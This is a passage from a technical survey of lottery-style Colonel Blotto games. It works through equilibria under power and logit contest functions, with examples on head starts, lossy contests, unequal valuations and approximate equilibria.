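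First-order conditions only establish that a player can't gain from a small change. In Tullock's puzzle, they hold at a point where a player would do better by spending nothing. Here R_i is at most 1, so returns in each battlefield diminish from the first unit, and an allocation that equalises marginal returns is the best one available. Against A's 30, 18, 12, B would get 3.87 by spreading the 40 units evenly and 2.86 by putting them all in the first battlefield.

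Diminishing returns also make the equilibrium unique. In a constant-sum game, each of B's equilibrium strategies is a best response to each of A's. A's allocation of 30, 18 and 12 has only one best response, so B has only one equilibrium strategy, even counting mixed ones. The same argument applies to A.

In *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, Duffy and Matros (2015) prove that Friedman's result holds for any number of players in an unbiased raffle. Each player divides their budget in proportion to the values and expects to win a share of the total value equal to their share of all the resources. If a third player with 100 units joined the example, all three would still divide their units 5 : 3 : 2, and they would expect to win 3, 2 and 5 respectively.

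Players still divide their spending as in Friedman's allocation if they can keep what they do not spend. Kovenock and Roberson solve this version for the raffle. Suppose each unspent unit is worth 1 to its owner and the battlefields are worth 100, 60 and 40. B still spends all 40 units, but A stops at 49.4 because one more unit would add less than 1 to A's expected winnings. Both divide their spending across the battlefields in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2. If the battlefields were worth 250 or more in total, A would also spend everything.

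### What draws resources to a battlefield

If R and b are the same in every battlefield, k_i is proportional to w_i, so the players divide their budgets in proportion to the values. The allocation is therefore the same for any common R up to 1. With R = 0.5 in all three battlefields, A still allocates 30, 18 and 12, but A's expected winnings fall from 6 to 5.51.

Suppose R falls to 0.5 in the second battlefield and remains 1 in the others. The table shows how the equilibrium changes.

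| | Battlefield 1 | Battlefield 2 | Battlefield 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A's units, R = 1 everywhere | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| B's units, R = 1 everywhere | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| A's units, R = 0.5 in battlefield 2 | 35.1 | 10.9 | 14.0 |
| B's units, R = 0.5 in battlefield 2 | 23.4 | 7.2 | 9.4 |
| A's chance, R = 0.5 in battlefield 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Both players move units out of the second battlefield, where a given percentage increase in units now has half its former effect on the odds. The extra units do not improve A's chances in the other two battlefields, because B adds units there in the same proportion. A's expected winnings fall to 5.85, and the whole loss comes from the second battlefield.

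Robson stresses that a change in one battlefield alters spending in all of them. The chances of winning the other battlefields stay the same, however, because they depend only on ρ and on each battlefield's own bias and exponent.

Raising R_i usually increases spending on battlefield i, but it can also reduce it. A higher R_i makes spending more effective at changing the odds, which raises k_i, but it also makes the richer player more certain to win, which lowers the benefit of changing the odds. With equal budgets, only the first effect occurs, so spending on a battlefield always rises with its R_i. (Robson's proposition states that this increase is b_i + 1, but the proof shows only that it is positive.) In an unbiased battlefield with R_i at most 1, the second effect can outweigh the first only if one budget is more than about 4.7 times the other.

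When a battlefield's value rises, both players spend more on it and cut spending on all the others by the same proportion. In the example with R = 1 everywhere, each player spends half their budget on the first battlefield, so a 1% rise in its value cuts spending on each of the other two by about 0.5%. Both players also expect to win more, because their chances of winning stay the same and the prize is larger.

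#### Bias and evenly matched battlefields

As in a single contest, spending on a battlefield is highest when the bias gives both players an even chance of winning it. With fixed budgets, that bias is b_i = ρ^(R_i), where the handicap exactly cancels A's larger budget. In a raffle with 60 units against 40, that bias is 2/3.

Suppose A instead has a bias of 4 in the first battlefield, which is worth 5. A's chance of winning it rises to 0.86, and A's allocation changes from 30, 18, 12 to 20.3, 23.8, 15.9. A now puts less into the first battlefield than the second, even though the first is the most valuable. B also moves resources away from the first battlefield, because B has little chance of winning there.

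Marketing researchers had this result long before contest theorists. Uchiyama (1966), in *販売力を考慮したときの広告費の最適配分*, a short Japanese paper on the best allocation of advertising money, added "selling power" to Friedman's model. Uchiyama measured a brand's selling power as the proportion of shops that stock it times its share of their shelf space. The model weights each firm's advertising by its selling power, so the bias b is the ratio of the two firms' selling powers, and the solution is Robson's formula with R = 1.

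Uchiyama finds that when the firms have equal budgets, they should spend more than the proportional share in markets where their selling power is similar, and less in lopsided markets. For example, if two markets are the same size, and selling power is split equally in one and 80% to 20% in the other, each firm should spend 61% of its budget in the first and 39% in the second. Uchiyama says, without giving data, that advertisers already did something similar from experience.

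### Who gains from noise and from bias

A's odds in battlefield i are b_i·(X_A/X_B)^(R_i). If A has the larger budget, the ratio X_A/X_B is above 1, so lowering R_i lowers A's chance of winning that battlefield. Robson proves that raising any R_i helps the richer player and hurts the poorer one, whatever the bias. If the budgets are equal, changing R_i doesn't affect either player's expected winnings.

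A lower R_i gives luck more influence, so A gains less from having more units. If all three battlefields in the example had R = 0.25, B would expect to win 4.75 of the total value of 10, compared with 4.49 at R = 0.5 and 4 in the raffle. Under the winner-take-all rule, B would expect only 3.33 in the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson describe for four or more equally valued battlefields worth 10 in total.

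Robson's result assumes that the bias stays the same when R changes. If A's bias comes from the quality of each unit, it changes with R, as in the single contest. A higher R then helps the player with the larger quality-adjusted budget, who may have fewer units.

Bias can also leave the richer player with less than half the total value. Robson proves that this can happen even when the richer player spends more in every battlefield. Suppose A's bias in the first battlefield is 0.25 and the other two are unbiased raffles. A spends 27.1, 19.7 and 13.1 in the three battlefields and B spends 18.1, 13.1 and 8.8, so A spends about 50% more than B in each. But A wins the first battlefield, which is the most valuable, with probability only 0.27, and A's expected total value is 4.36, compared with B's 5.64.

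A cannot do better by abandoning the first battlefield and moving all its units to the other two. A already has a 0.6 chance of winning each of those, where returns are diminishing, and the first units sent to the first battlefield are worth more than the last units sent to the others.

An election campaign could produce this outcome if the better-funded party is unpopular in the most valuable districts. But the result depends on the bias multiplying effective spending at any scale, which is hard to check when the parties' budgets rarely change much between elections.

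### Exponents above 1

In *Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game*, Xu and Zhou (2018) prove that a pure equilibrium exists for any values and budgets when R is at most 1 in every battlefield. They also construct games in which only one battlefield has R above 1 and no pure equilibrium exists.

When R is above 1, returns increase at low levels of spending, so a player may do better by spending nothing on some battlefields and concentrating on others. The first-order conditions still give the proportional allocation, but it may no longer be a best response.

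Suppose R = 2, two battlefields are worth 1 each, and A has 2 units against B's 1. The first-order conditions give an even split for both players, so A plays 1, 1 and B plays 0.5, 0.5. B wins each battlefield with probability 0.2 and expects to win 0.4 in total. If B instead sends its whole unit to one battlefield, it matches A's spending there and expects to win 0.5 in total, so the even split is not an equilibrium.

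No other pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium either. If both players send resources to every battlefield, an equilibrium must satisfy the first-order conditions, and only the even split does. Neither player can leave a battlefield empty in equilibrium because, as in a single contest, the rival would then have no best amount to send there.

The game does have a simple equilibrium in mixed strategies. A splits the 2 units evenly, and B tosses a coin to choose a battlefield and sends everything there. B cannot expect to win more than 0.5 against an even split. As long as B tosses the coin, A cannot hold B below 0.5 either, because with any uneven split A loses more in the battlefield it weakens than it gains in the other. By comparison, B would expect to win 0.67 in a raffle.

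#### Abandoning a battlefield with equal budgets

The problem also arises when budgets are equal. Suppose R = 3 and there are five battlefields worth 1 each. If both players split their budgets evenly, each expects to win 2.5. If A instead abandons one battlefield and divides the budget evenly among the other four, A outspends B by 25% in each of them. A's odds of winning each are then 1.25³, or 1.95 to 1, so A wins each with probability 0.66 and expects to win 2.65 in total.

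The table shows the value of R above which a player does better by abandoning one of n equally valued battlefields than by splitting the budget evenly across all of them. When budgets are unequal, the poorer player is the one who gains from this.

| Number of battlefields | Equal budgets | Budgets of 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | never | 1.58 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2.12 | 1.41 |
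| Limit as n grows | 2 | 1.38 |

The limits equal the thresholds for a single contest with costly effort. With equal budgets, a player who abandons a battlefield worth 1 loses an expected 0.5. If there are many other battlefields, the player can spread the x units saved thinly across them, and each unit earns the marginal return R·p(1 − p)/x. The total gain is R·p(1 − p), which is R/4 at p = 1/2. This gain exceeds the 0.5 loss when R is above 2, which is also when a player in a contest for one prize would rather stay out. With few battlefields, each receives a larger share of the saved units, so diminishing returns reduce the gain and raise the threshold.

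With many battlefields, the same calculation shows that the poorer player gains by abandoning one when R·p is above 1, where p is the richer player's chance of winning. For any R above 1, this happens if the budgets are unequal enough. At R = 1.1, this requires the richer player's budget to be more than about eight times the poorer player's. An exponent slightly above 1 therefore preserves the pure equilibrium when budgets are similar but can eliminate it when they are very unequal.

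#### Different exponents on different fronts

Xu and Zhou found that a high exponent on one battlefield can be enough to keep the solution to the first-order conditions from being an equilibrium. Suppose A again has 2 units and B has 1, and two battlefields are worth 1 each, but R is 3 in the first and 1 in the second. Under the first-order conditions, both players send 57% of their units to the first battlefield. B then wins the first with probability 0.11 and the second with probability 0.33, for an expected total of 0.44. B could raise this to 0.54 by giving up the first battlefield, where the larger force almost always wins, and sending everything to the second.

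*Contests in two fronts* (De Miguel-Arribas, Morón-Vidal and colleagues, 2023) studies this combination with a different prize. One front has R above 1 and represents conventional war or expensive marketing, while the other has R below 1 and represents guerrilla warfare or cheap marketing. A player who wins both fronts takes all the resources of both sides. If each player wins one front, both keep what they started with. In a second version of the game, each instead takes all the resources sent to the front they won.

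Whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on the ratio of the budgets. In the version where players keep their resources after a tie, no pure equilibrium exists when the budgets are very unequal, while in the second version none exists when they are similar. De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues interpret the lack of a pure equilibrium as peace, because neither player settles on an allocation for a fight.

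That interpretation is doubtful, because players can still fight by randomising when there is no pure equilibrium, as B does with the coin toss. Total resources are also the same in both versions, so any expected loss for one side is an expected gain for the other, which gives the other side a reason to fight.

### Players who value the battlefields differently

So far both players have attached the same values to the battlefields. Now let w_Ai be A's value for battlefield i and w_Bi be B's. Dividing the first-order conditions now gives

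y_i/x_i = μ·w_Bi/w_Ai,

where μ is λ_A/λ_B. The ratio of spending is no longer the same everywhere, because each player spends relatively more where they value the prize more than the rival does.

Suppose an unbiased raffle decides each of two battlefields and each player has 12 units. A values the battlefields at 3 and 1, and B values them at 1 and 3. In equilibrium, each player puts 9 units on the battlefield they value more and 3 on the other, and each expects to win 2.5. If both split their units evenly, each would expect only 2. The game is no longer constant-sum, so both players can gain at once.

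In this symmetric example μ is 1, and each player spends in proportion to their own values. In general μ is unknown and must satisfy the condition that B's total spending is ρ times A's. In a raffle, this condition is a polynomial equation in μ of degree up to 2n − 1. Two battlefields give a cubic, and three give a quintic, which has no general solution in radicals.

This helps explain why descriptions of the literature differ. Osório (2013), in *The lottery Blotto game*, reports being able to compute all pure equilibria, whatever the players' values. Duffy and Matros present this as a generalisation of Friedman's result, but Vu and colleagues point out that the solutions are numerical approximations and that there is generally no convenient formula when the players' values differ. Finding μ with a computer is easy, so the lack of a formula matters more for proving general results than for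 solving a particular game.

#### More than one equilibrium

In *A lottery Blotto game with heterogeneous items of asymmetric valuations*, Kim, Kim and Kim (2018) prove that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of players and characterise all equilibria in the two-player case. Liu and colleagues report that the paper includes an example with more than one pure equilibrium.

Multiple equilibria can occur even with two battlefields and equal budgets. Suppose players A and B each have 100 units, A values the battlefields at 10 and 1, and B values them at 1 and 10. With an unbiased raffle, the cubic equation for μ has three positive solutions, and each gives an equilibrium.

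| A's allocation | B's allocation | A's expected winnings | B's expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.9, 9.1 | 9.1, 90.9 | 9.18 | 9.18 |
| 99.3, 0.7 | 58.9, 41.1 | 6.29 | 10.21 |
| 41.1, 58.9 | 0.7, 99.3 | 10.21 | 6.29 |

In the second row, B sends more than half the budget to the first battlefield, which is worth only 1 to B. This forces A to keep nearly everything there. Because A has left almost nothing in the other battlefield, B can win it with probability 0.98 using 41 units, and more units would add very little. In the third row the roles are reversed, and A attacks the battlefield that B values most.

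Each player prefers to be the attacker, and the model does not determine which equilibrium they reach. The extra equilibria appear only when the players disagree strongly about the values. If A's values are k and 1 and B's are 1 and k, then until k exceeds about 5.8, the only pure equilibrium is the one in which each player concentrates on their favourite.

Li and Zheng (2022), in *Pure strategy Nash Equilibrium in 2-contestant generalized lottery Colonel Blotto games*, allow each battlefield to have its own R and bias and, according to Liu and colleagues, find sufficient conditions for a unique pure equilibrium. Keeping R at 1 or below guarantees uniqueness when the players' values agree, but the example shows that it is not sufficient by itself when they differ.

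#### Best responses and moving first

A player who knows the rival's allocation does not need to solve for an equilibrium. Kovenock and Arjona (2019), in *A full characterization of best-response functions in the lottery Colonel Blotto game*, find the best response for the raffle. B's marginal return in battlefield i is w_Bi·x_i/(x_i + y_i)². In the battlefields that B contests, this must equal λ_B, so

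x_i + y_i = √(w_Bi·x_i/λ_B).

The combined spending in each contested battlefield is therefore proportional to √(w_Bi·x_i), and B's budget determines λ_B. B sends nothing to battlefields where w_Bi/x_i, the return on the first unit, is at most λ_B. Kovenock and Arjona's formula uses only B's own values, so it works whether or not A shares them.

For example, suppose both players again value the three battlefields at 5, 3 and 2, but A concentrates on the first by playing 50, 5, 5 instead of 30, 18, 12. B's best response with 40 units is 19.2, 12.0, 8.8, which is close to its earlier allocation of 20, 12, 8. B's expected winnings nevertheless rise from 4 to 4.78. B expects to win less from the first battlefield, 1.39 instead of 2, but gains more than that from the other two, where A now has fewer units.

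When the players agree on the values, A can announce the equilibrium allocation in advance without losing anything, because 30, 18, 12 holds B to 4 whatever B does. When they disagree, announcing an allocation can be an advantage. In the earlier example, each player has 12 units, A values the two battlefields at 3 and 1, and B values them at 1 and 3. Suppose A commits first and B observes the choice. A then does best by committing to about 8.0, 4.0 instead of 9, 3. The extra unit in the battlefield B values more leads B to move forces there from the one A values more. A's expected winnings rise slightly, from 2.50 to 2.53, and B's fall from 2.50 to 2.35.

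Liu and colleagues analyse this kind of game for any values and budgets. They find a threshold ratio of the leader's budget to the follower's at which committing first gives the same result as moving simultaneously. In some games where the ratio is above this threshold, both players do better when one commits first, which cannot happen in a constant-sum game.

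## When players leave a battlefield empty: head starts and the logit form

Political parties often send almost no resources to some districts, even in the last days of a campaign. Robson wanted a model that allows this, which the power form with R at most 1 does not. A tiny amount is enough to take an undefended battlefield, so no battlefield stays empty. Sending nothing can be the best choice if the first unit sent to a battlefield adds only a limited amount to a player's expected winnings, even when the rival sends nothing there. Adding head starts to the power form limits this gain, and the logit form already limits it without them.

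### Head starts in the power form

Let h_Ai and h_Bi be the head starts of A and B in battlefield i. A's chance of winning it is

p_i = (h_Ai + x_i)^R / ((h_Ai + x_i)^R + (h_Bi + y_i)^R),

with R at most 1. Robson also allows a bias, left out here. A's marginal return is w_i·R·p_i(1 − p_i)/(h_Ai + x_i), which stays finite when x_i is zero because the head start keeps the denominator above zero.

Consider a raffle over two battlefields in which both players have the same budget X and the same head start h_i in battlefield i. If both send everything to battlefield 2, each has an even chance in both battlefields. One more unit in battlefield 2 is then worth w_2/(4(X + h_2)), and a first unit in battlefield 1 is worth w_1/(4h_1). Both players ignore battlefield 1 in equilibrium if and only if

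w_2/(X + h_2) ≥ w_1/h_1.

Because returns diminish, a player who cannot gain by moving one unit cannot gain by moving more.

For example, suppose each player has 12 units and the battlefields are worth 2 and 8. Without head starts, each player sends 2.4 units to the first battlefield and 9.6 to the second. If each player has a head start of 2 in both battlefields, each sends 1.2 units to the first and 10.8 to the second. With a head start of 4, both sides of the condition equal 0.5, and the players send nothing to the first battlefield.

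To set the amounts in between, players add the head starts in the battlefields they contest to their budgets, divide the total among those battlefields using the usual formula, and subtract each battlefield's head start. With head starts of 2, each player has 12 + 2 + 2 = 16 units of effective effort. The first battlefield has a fifth of the total value, so its share is 3.2 units. The head start provides 2 of these, and the player allocates the other 1.2.

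Robson's general result allows any number of battlefields and unequal players. Let λ_A be A's marginal return in the battlefields that both players contest, and let q_j be A's chance in battlefield j when neither player spends anything there. Both players leave j empty if

w_j·R_j·q_j(1 − q_j)/h_Aj ≤ λ_A

and the same holds for B, with h_Bj and λ_B. A battlefield is therefore more likely to stay empty if it has a low value, large head starts or a lopsided starting position.

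Small changes in an ignored battlefield, unlike those in a contested one, do not affect spending anywhere. If the head starts in the example are 6, the players ignore the first battlefield until its value exceeds 2.67. Raising its value from 2 to 2.5 therefore increases each player's expected winnings by 0.25, but neither player changes their spending.

Robson considers only equilibria in which both players contest a battlefield or both ignore it, but one player can also stay out alone. Suppose A has a head start of 10 in the first battlefield and there are no other head starts. B then sends about 0.7 units there, and A sends none because A already wins it with probability 0.94. If A's head start is 12 or more, B stays out too, which leaves the battlefield empty, and A wins it for certain.

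Equal head starts matter in the raffle because they make each new unit a smaller part of the total. Under the winner-take-all rule, only the difference between head starts counts, so equal ones cancel out. Paarporn and Marden describe a winner-take-all version in which A wins a battlefield if A's allocation plus a head start at least matches B's allocation. They suggest that a head start may come from resources a player committed at an earlier stage. Researchers have found a formula for the players' expected winnings when every head start favours the same player, but only for the General Lotto game, a variant in which players must stay within their budgets only on average.

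### When part of the prize goes to nobody

Maljkovic, Nilsson and Geroliminis (2025), in *Resource-Splitting Games with Tullock-Based Lossy Contests*, object to another feature of the raffle. If only one company serves a region, the raffle gives it the whole market, however few vehicles it sends. In their model, demand that nobody meets is lost. With two players, A receives

w_i·x_i/(x_i + y_i + ε_i)

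from battlefield i, where ε_i is a positive constant. B receives the same expression with y_i on top, and the remaining w_i·ε_i/(x_i + y_i + ε_i) goes to nobody.

The constant acts like the spending of a fictitious third player. Maljkovic and colleagues derive the formula from a fairness rule that divides each prize in proportion to participation, counting the fictitious player as a participant. The real players' shares do not add up to one, so the formula is not a contest success function in the usual sense, and the game is not constant-sum.

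A player who spends nothing on a battlefield receives nothing from it, but the first unit sent to an empty battlefield is worth only about w_i/ε_i. Because of this limit, players may leave a battlefield empty. The table uses the earlier example, in which each player has 12 units and the battlefields are worth 2 and 8. The head start or loss constant is the same in both battlefields.

| Head start or loss constant | Units each player sends to battlefield 1, with head starts | Units each player sends to battlefield 1, with losses |
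|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

With losses, the players abandon the first battlefield only when the constant reaches about 13.9. A head start gives a player half of an empty battlefield, so the player gains less by entering.

Competition can leave a battlefield empty even when using it would raise the players' combined winnings. With a loss constant of 20, each player sends all 12 units to the second battlefield, although their combined winnings would be highest if about 1.3 of the 24 units went to the first. Each player favours the second battlefield because part of what it gains there comes from the other player.

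#### Computing the equilibrium

In the Blotto version, each player has a fixed budget and may also pay a cost per unit sent to each battlefield. Maljkovic and colleagues show that this game has exactly one equilibrium, for any number of players, when the players agree on each battlefield's value. The difficulty is not knowing in advance which battlefields each player will leave empty.

Their first method guesses the pattern of empty battlefields and solves for the rest. Suppose there are two players, no costs, and both players contest every battlefield. Let t_i = x_i + y_i + ε_i. The first-order conditions are

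w_i(y_i + ε_i)/t_i² = λ_A and w_i(x_i + ε_i)/t_i² = λ_B.

Adding them gives

w_i(t_i + ε_i)/t_i² = λ_A + λ_B.

For any value of λ_A + λ_B, this is a quadratic equation with one positive solution for t_i. A computer can quickly find the value of λ_A + λ_B at which the t_i add up, as they must, to the two budgets plus all the loss constants. Each player's budget then determines that player's λ and allocation. If an amount comes out negative, the guessed pattern was wrong and the computer tries another.

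The published procedure needs two corrections. First, it stops when all the amounts in contested battlefields are positive, but a wrong pattern can pass that test. In the example with a loss constant of 4, it could accept both players sending all 12 units to the battlefield worth 2, although a first unit in the other would be worth far more. It must also check that neither player would gain by entering a battlefield they have left empty. Second, the single equation for λ_A + λ_B works only if the same players contest every battlefield. If A skips a battlefield that B contests, only λ_B applies there, and the two budget equations must be solved together.

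The number of patterns, (2^K − 1)^N for K battlefields and N players, also grows quickly. With two players, it rises from 49 for three battlefields to more than a million for ten. For larger games, Maljkovic and colleagues offer an iterative method. Each player repeatedly shifts resources towards battlefields with higher marginal returns and adjusts the result to fit the budget. If the process does not converge, it restarts with smaller steps. Players need to know only the total participation in each battlefield, not what each rival sent. Maljkovic and colleagues test the method on a ride-hailing market in which three companies divide their fleets among four regions.

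### Equal budgets under the logit form

Vu and colleagues include the logit form in their study of lottery Blotto games, but they construct approximate equilibria and describe the exact solution of the general game as an open problem. The pure equilibria are easy to derive when the players agree on the values, R is the same everywhere and b = 1.

Under the logit form, A's expected winnings depend only on the leads x_i − y_i. One more unit in battlefield i is worth w_i·R·p_i(1 − p_i) to either player. In equilibrium, if both players have units in several battlefields, w_i·p_i(1 − p_i) must therefore be equal in all of them. This condition is not enough to identify the equilibrium, unlike the corresponding condition under the power form with R at most 1.

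Suppose A has units in battlefield i and B has units in a different battlefield j. If A moves one unit from i to j, A's lead falls by one in i and rises by one in j. If B moves one unit from j to i, the leads change the same way. Since the game is constant-sum, a change in the leads that hurts A helps B. In equilibrium neither player can gain by moving a unit, so either move must leave A's winnings unchanged. The same holds for any smaller amount.

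That requires the marginal returns in i and j to be equal and the curvatures in the two battlefields to sum to zero. The second requirement means that p_i + p_j = 1, so p(1 − p) is the same in both battlefields and the returns can be equal only if w_i = w_j. If all the battlefields have different values, the only possible pure equilibrium has both players sending everything to the most valuable battlefield, because otherwise a player would gain by moving units to a more valuable battlefield that is empty.

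Mazur (2017), in *A Partial Solution to Continuous Blotto*, notes the underlying problem that one player has increasing returns where the other has diminishing returns, as in a single logit contest. Mazur also notes an exception for two equally valued battlefields and equal budgets. A lead in one battlefield is then an equal deficit in the other, so every pair of allocations gives a tie and is an equilibrium.

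Now let the values be 5, 3 and 2, and let both players have the same budget. If both send everything to the first battlefield, all three contests are even and each player expects to win 5. Suppose A moves s units to the second battlefield and t units to the third. Let g(z) be the amount by which a lead of z raises the chance of winning above 1/2. A's expected winnings change by

3·g(s) + 2·g(t) − 5·g(s + t).

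A larger lead gives a larger advantage, so g(s) and g(t) are no greater than g(s + t). The gain is therefore at most (3 + 2 − 5)·g(s + t), which is zero. This holds for every R and every budget because 5 is at least 3 + 2. Any actual move makes A strictly worse off, so this is the only equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

With 40 units each, the power form with R at most 1 gives the proportional split 20, 12, 8, and the logit form gives 40, 0, 0. In a raffle, A expects to win 6.67 by playing 20, 12, 8 against 40, 0, 0, because A is certain to win the two undefended battlefields. Under the logit form with R = 0.1, A expects only 4.28 from the same split. Sending 12 units to the undefended battlefield worth 3 raises A's chance of winning it from 0.50 to 0.77, which does not make up for being 20 units behind on the battlefield worth 5.

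The proportional split fails under the logit form because, as in a single contest, the marginal return at equal spending does not fall when both players spend more. The players therefore have no reason to stop moving units to the most valuable battlefield.

If the most valuable battlefield is worth less than the others combined, concentrating everything there is an equilibrium only when R or the budgets are small. With values of 4, 3 and 3 and equal budgets X, it is an equilibrium when R·X is at most about 2.63. Above that, a player gains by giving up the first battlefield and splitting the budget between the other two, and no pure equilibrium exists. At R = 0.05, for example, the players concentrate their units if they have 40 each but must randomise if they have 60 each. Under the power form, the same increase in both budgets would not change how the players divide them.

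With three equally valued battlefields and equal budgets, there is no pure equilibrium at any R. A player who knows the rival's allocation can copy it, then take a few units from one battlefield and share them between the other two. The two small leads add more to the player's payoff than the one deficit of the same total size takes away. The same kind of move defeats every allocation in the classic Blotto game.

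#### Safe districts

A head start in the logit form is a bias, with b = e^(R(h_A − h_B)), so it can make both players leave even the most valuable battlefield empty. Suppose the values are again 5, 3 and 2, each player has 40 units, R = 0.02, and A has a bias of 9 in the first battlefield. Both players then send everything to the second. A wins the first with probability 0.9 without sending any units there, and B could reduce that only to 0.80 by sending all 40 units.

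Parties treat safe districts similarly. However, this equilibrium holds only if the budgets are small relative to the bias. If each side had 60 units, B would do better to attack the first battlefield.

### Unequal budgets under the logit form

Suppose A has 60 units, B has 40, the three battlefields are worth 5, 3 and 2, and R = 0.1. If both players send everything to the first battlefield, A leads there by 20 units and wins it with probability 0.88. One more unit there is worth 0.052 to either player, compared with 0.075 in the second battlefield, where neither has any units, so both gain by moving some units to the second.

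A's best response is to send about 55.6 units to the first battlefield, 4.4 to the second and none to the third, which raises A's expected winnings only from 6.90 to 6.96. B can raise its expected winnings from 3.10 to 4.43 by giving up the first battlefield and sending about 22.7 units to the second and 17.3 to the third. Since all the values differ, no other pure equilibrium is possible, so the players must randomise.

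At lower values of R, a lead of 20 units is less decisive, so B has less reason to leave the first battlefield. For R up to about 0.046, it is still an equilibrium for both players to send everything there. At R = 0.04, A wins the first battlefield with probability 0.69 and expects to win 5.95 in total.

#### A claimed pure equilibrium

Ferdowsi, Sanjab and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Colonel Blotto Game*, reach a different conclusion for a closely related rule. They wanted a smooth version of the winner-take-all rule that would spare players the need to randomise, and gave A a share

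p_i = 1/2 + arctan(k(x_i − y_i))/π

of each battlefield. Like R in the logit form, k determines how strongly a lead affects the outcome. Ferdowsi and colleagues report infinitely many pure equilibria when k is large enough. In all of them B chooses any allocation that uses the whole budget, and the richer player A answers with a particular lead in every battlefield.

Ferdowsi and colleagues' solution describes a game in which A moves second, after seeing B's allocation, so these are not equilibria of a game with simultaneous choices. With budgets of 60 and 40, values of 5, 3 and 2, and k = 1, suppose B plays 20, 12, 8. A responds with about 28.3, 18.4, 13.2, which leaves B with an expected payoff of 0.46. If A's allocation stays the same, B can switch to 0, 23, 17 and expect 4.69. Ferdowsi and colleagues prove that A's payoff has a unique maximum and no local minimum, so B can always improve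 on the proposed allocation.

### Randomising under the logit form

These games always have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Mazur cites Glicksberg's theorem, which applies because winnings change continuously with the allocations.

One case with two battlefields has a simple solution. Suppose each battlefield is worth 1, A has 60 units, B has 40 and R = 0.05. A splits the budget evenly, and B sends all 40 units to one battlefield chosen by a coin toss. B then expects to win 0.805, compared with 0.755 from an even split. A wants the same lead in both battlefields, while B wants the leads to be as unequal as possible. Because A cannot tell which battlefield B will choose, A does best by splitting evenly. The power form produced the same pair of strategies in the earlier example with R = 2 and budgets of 2 and 1, but the logit form can produce them at low values of R.

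When R is above about 0.07, the even split is no longer A's best response to B's coin toss. A does better by favouring one battlefield and hoping that B chooses it, so A has to randomise too.

More generally, Mazur proves that if there are two battlefields and the outcome in each is a polynomial of degree N in the difference between the allocations, there is an equilibrium in which each player randomises over at most N + 2 allocations. The logistic curve is not a polynomial, but a polynomial that passes through several of its points can approximate it. A closer approximation needs a higher degree, which makes the equilibrium harder to find.

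Mazur also describes a numerical method that does not require a polynomial. It restricts both players to allocations in multiples of some small unit and uses linear programming to find the probabilities that give a player the highest guaranteed winnings. A smaller unit makes the answer more accurate but the computation slower, and the resulting strategies may use many more allocations than an exact equilibrium needs.

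## From lottery to winner-take-all: what happens as R grows

*Discriminatory power and pure strategy Nash equilibrium in the lottery Blotto game* shows that a power-form Blotto game may have no pure equilibrium once R exceeds 1 in even one battlefield. A logit game may have none at any R. At very large R, both games are almost the same as the classic Colonel Blotto game, which researchers understand much better. Vu and colleagues therefore use a strategy designed for the classic game in the lottery game and work out how much a player could gain by abandoning it. If neither player can gain more than a stated small amount, the strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

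### Near-ties

A lottery differs noticeably from the winner-take-all rule only when the two allocations are close. Suppose b = 1, and count a difference of more than 5 percentage points as noticeable. The player with fewer units must then have more than a 5% chance of winning, which means the odds against that player are shorter than 19 to 1. Under the power form, this happens when the larger allocation is less than 19^(1/R) times the smaller. Under the logit form, it happens when the allocations differ by less than ln(19)/R, or about 2.94/R units.

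In a power-form contest with R = 20, a player must commit about 1.16 times as much as the opponent to have a 95% chance of winning, so 60 units against 52 falls just short. At R = 100 the required ratio is only 1.03, and 60 units against 58 is enough. In a logit contest, the lead required for the same chance falls from 59 units at R = 0.05 to 0.6 units at R = 5.

However high R is, the contest is nearly a coin toss when the two allocations are close enough. At R = 1,000, a player who sends 60 units against 59.99 wins with probability 0.54. A player who knew the rival's exact allocation could create near-ties deliberately. Randomising makes near-ties rare, which is why a strategy from the classic game can work in the lottery game.

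### The independently uniform strategy

Let A have the larger budget, and suppose the players agree on the values, which sum to W. In the standard equilibrium of the classic game, the amount A sends to battlefield i is equally likely to be anything from 0 to

T_i = 2·X_A·w_i/W.

B sends nothing to a given battlefield with probability 1 − X_B/X_A and otherwise draws from the same range as A. These amounts meet each player's budget on average, but the classic game requires them to meet it in every draw, which is sometimes impossible.

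Vu and colleagues avoid the problem with what they call the independently uniform strategy:

1. Draw a number for each battlefield from its distribution, independently of the others.
2. Add up the numbers.
3. Multiply each number by the budget divided by that total.

For example, let A have 60 units and B have 40, with battlefields worth 5, 3 and 2. A draws from the ranges 0 to 60, 0 to 36 and 0 to 24. If A draws 45, 9 and 18, the total is 72, so A multiplies each number by 60/72 and sends 37.5, 7.5 and 15. B has a 1/3 chance of drawing zero for each battlefield. If B draws 0, 27 and 21, the total is 48, and B sends 0, 22.5 and 17.5. If B draws all zeros, there is nothing to rescale, and Vu and colleagues let B send nothing. The chance of this is 1 in 27 with three battlefields, but only about 1 in 3.5 billion with 20.

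Rescaling keeps each player within budget but changes the distributions, so A's amounts are no longer exactly uniform. The change is small when there are many battlefields, because high and low draws tend to cancel out. If n battlefields have equal values, the standard deviation of A's total before rescaling is 58% of the budget divided by √n, which is 33% of the budget with three battlefields, 5.8% with 100 and 0.6% with 10,000. B's total varies more because some of B's amounts are zero. If B has 40 units and A has 60, the standard deviation of B's total is 10% of B's budget with 100 battlefields.

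#### When the players disagree about values

The strategy also works when the players value the battlefields differently. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) gives the distributions for this case. Each player acts as if every unit had a price, λ_A for A and λ_B for B. Battlefield i then resembles an all-pay auction for a prize worth w_Ai/λ_A units to A and w_Bi/λ_B units to B. The player with the higher prize value draws the number of units to send uniformly between zero and the lower value. The other player sends nothing with probability 1 − (lower/higher) and otherwise draws from the same uniform distribution.

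The prices must make each player's average spending equal that player's budget, and more than one pair can do this. Kovenock and Roberson show that different pairs can lead to equilibria with different payoffs, so two players who both use this method also need to use the same pair.

### The error from rescaling

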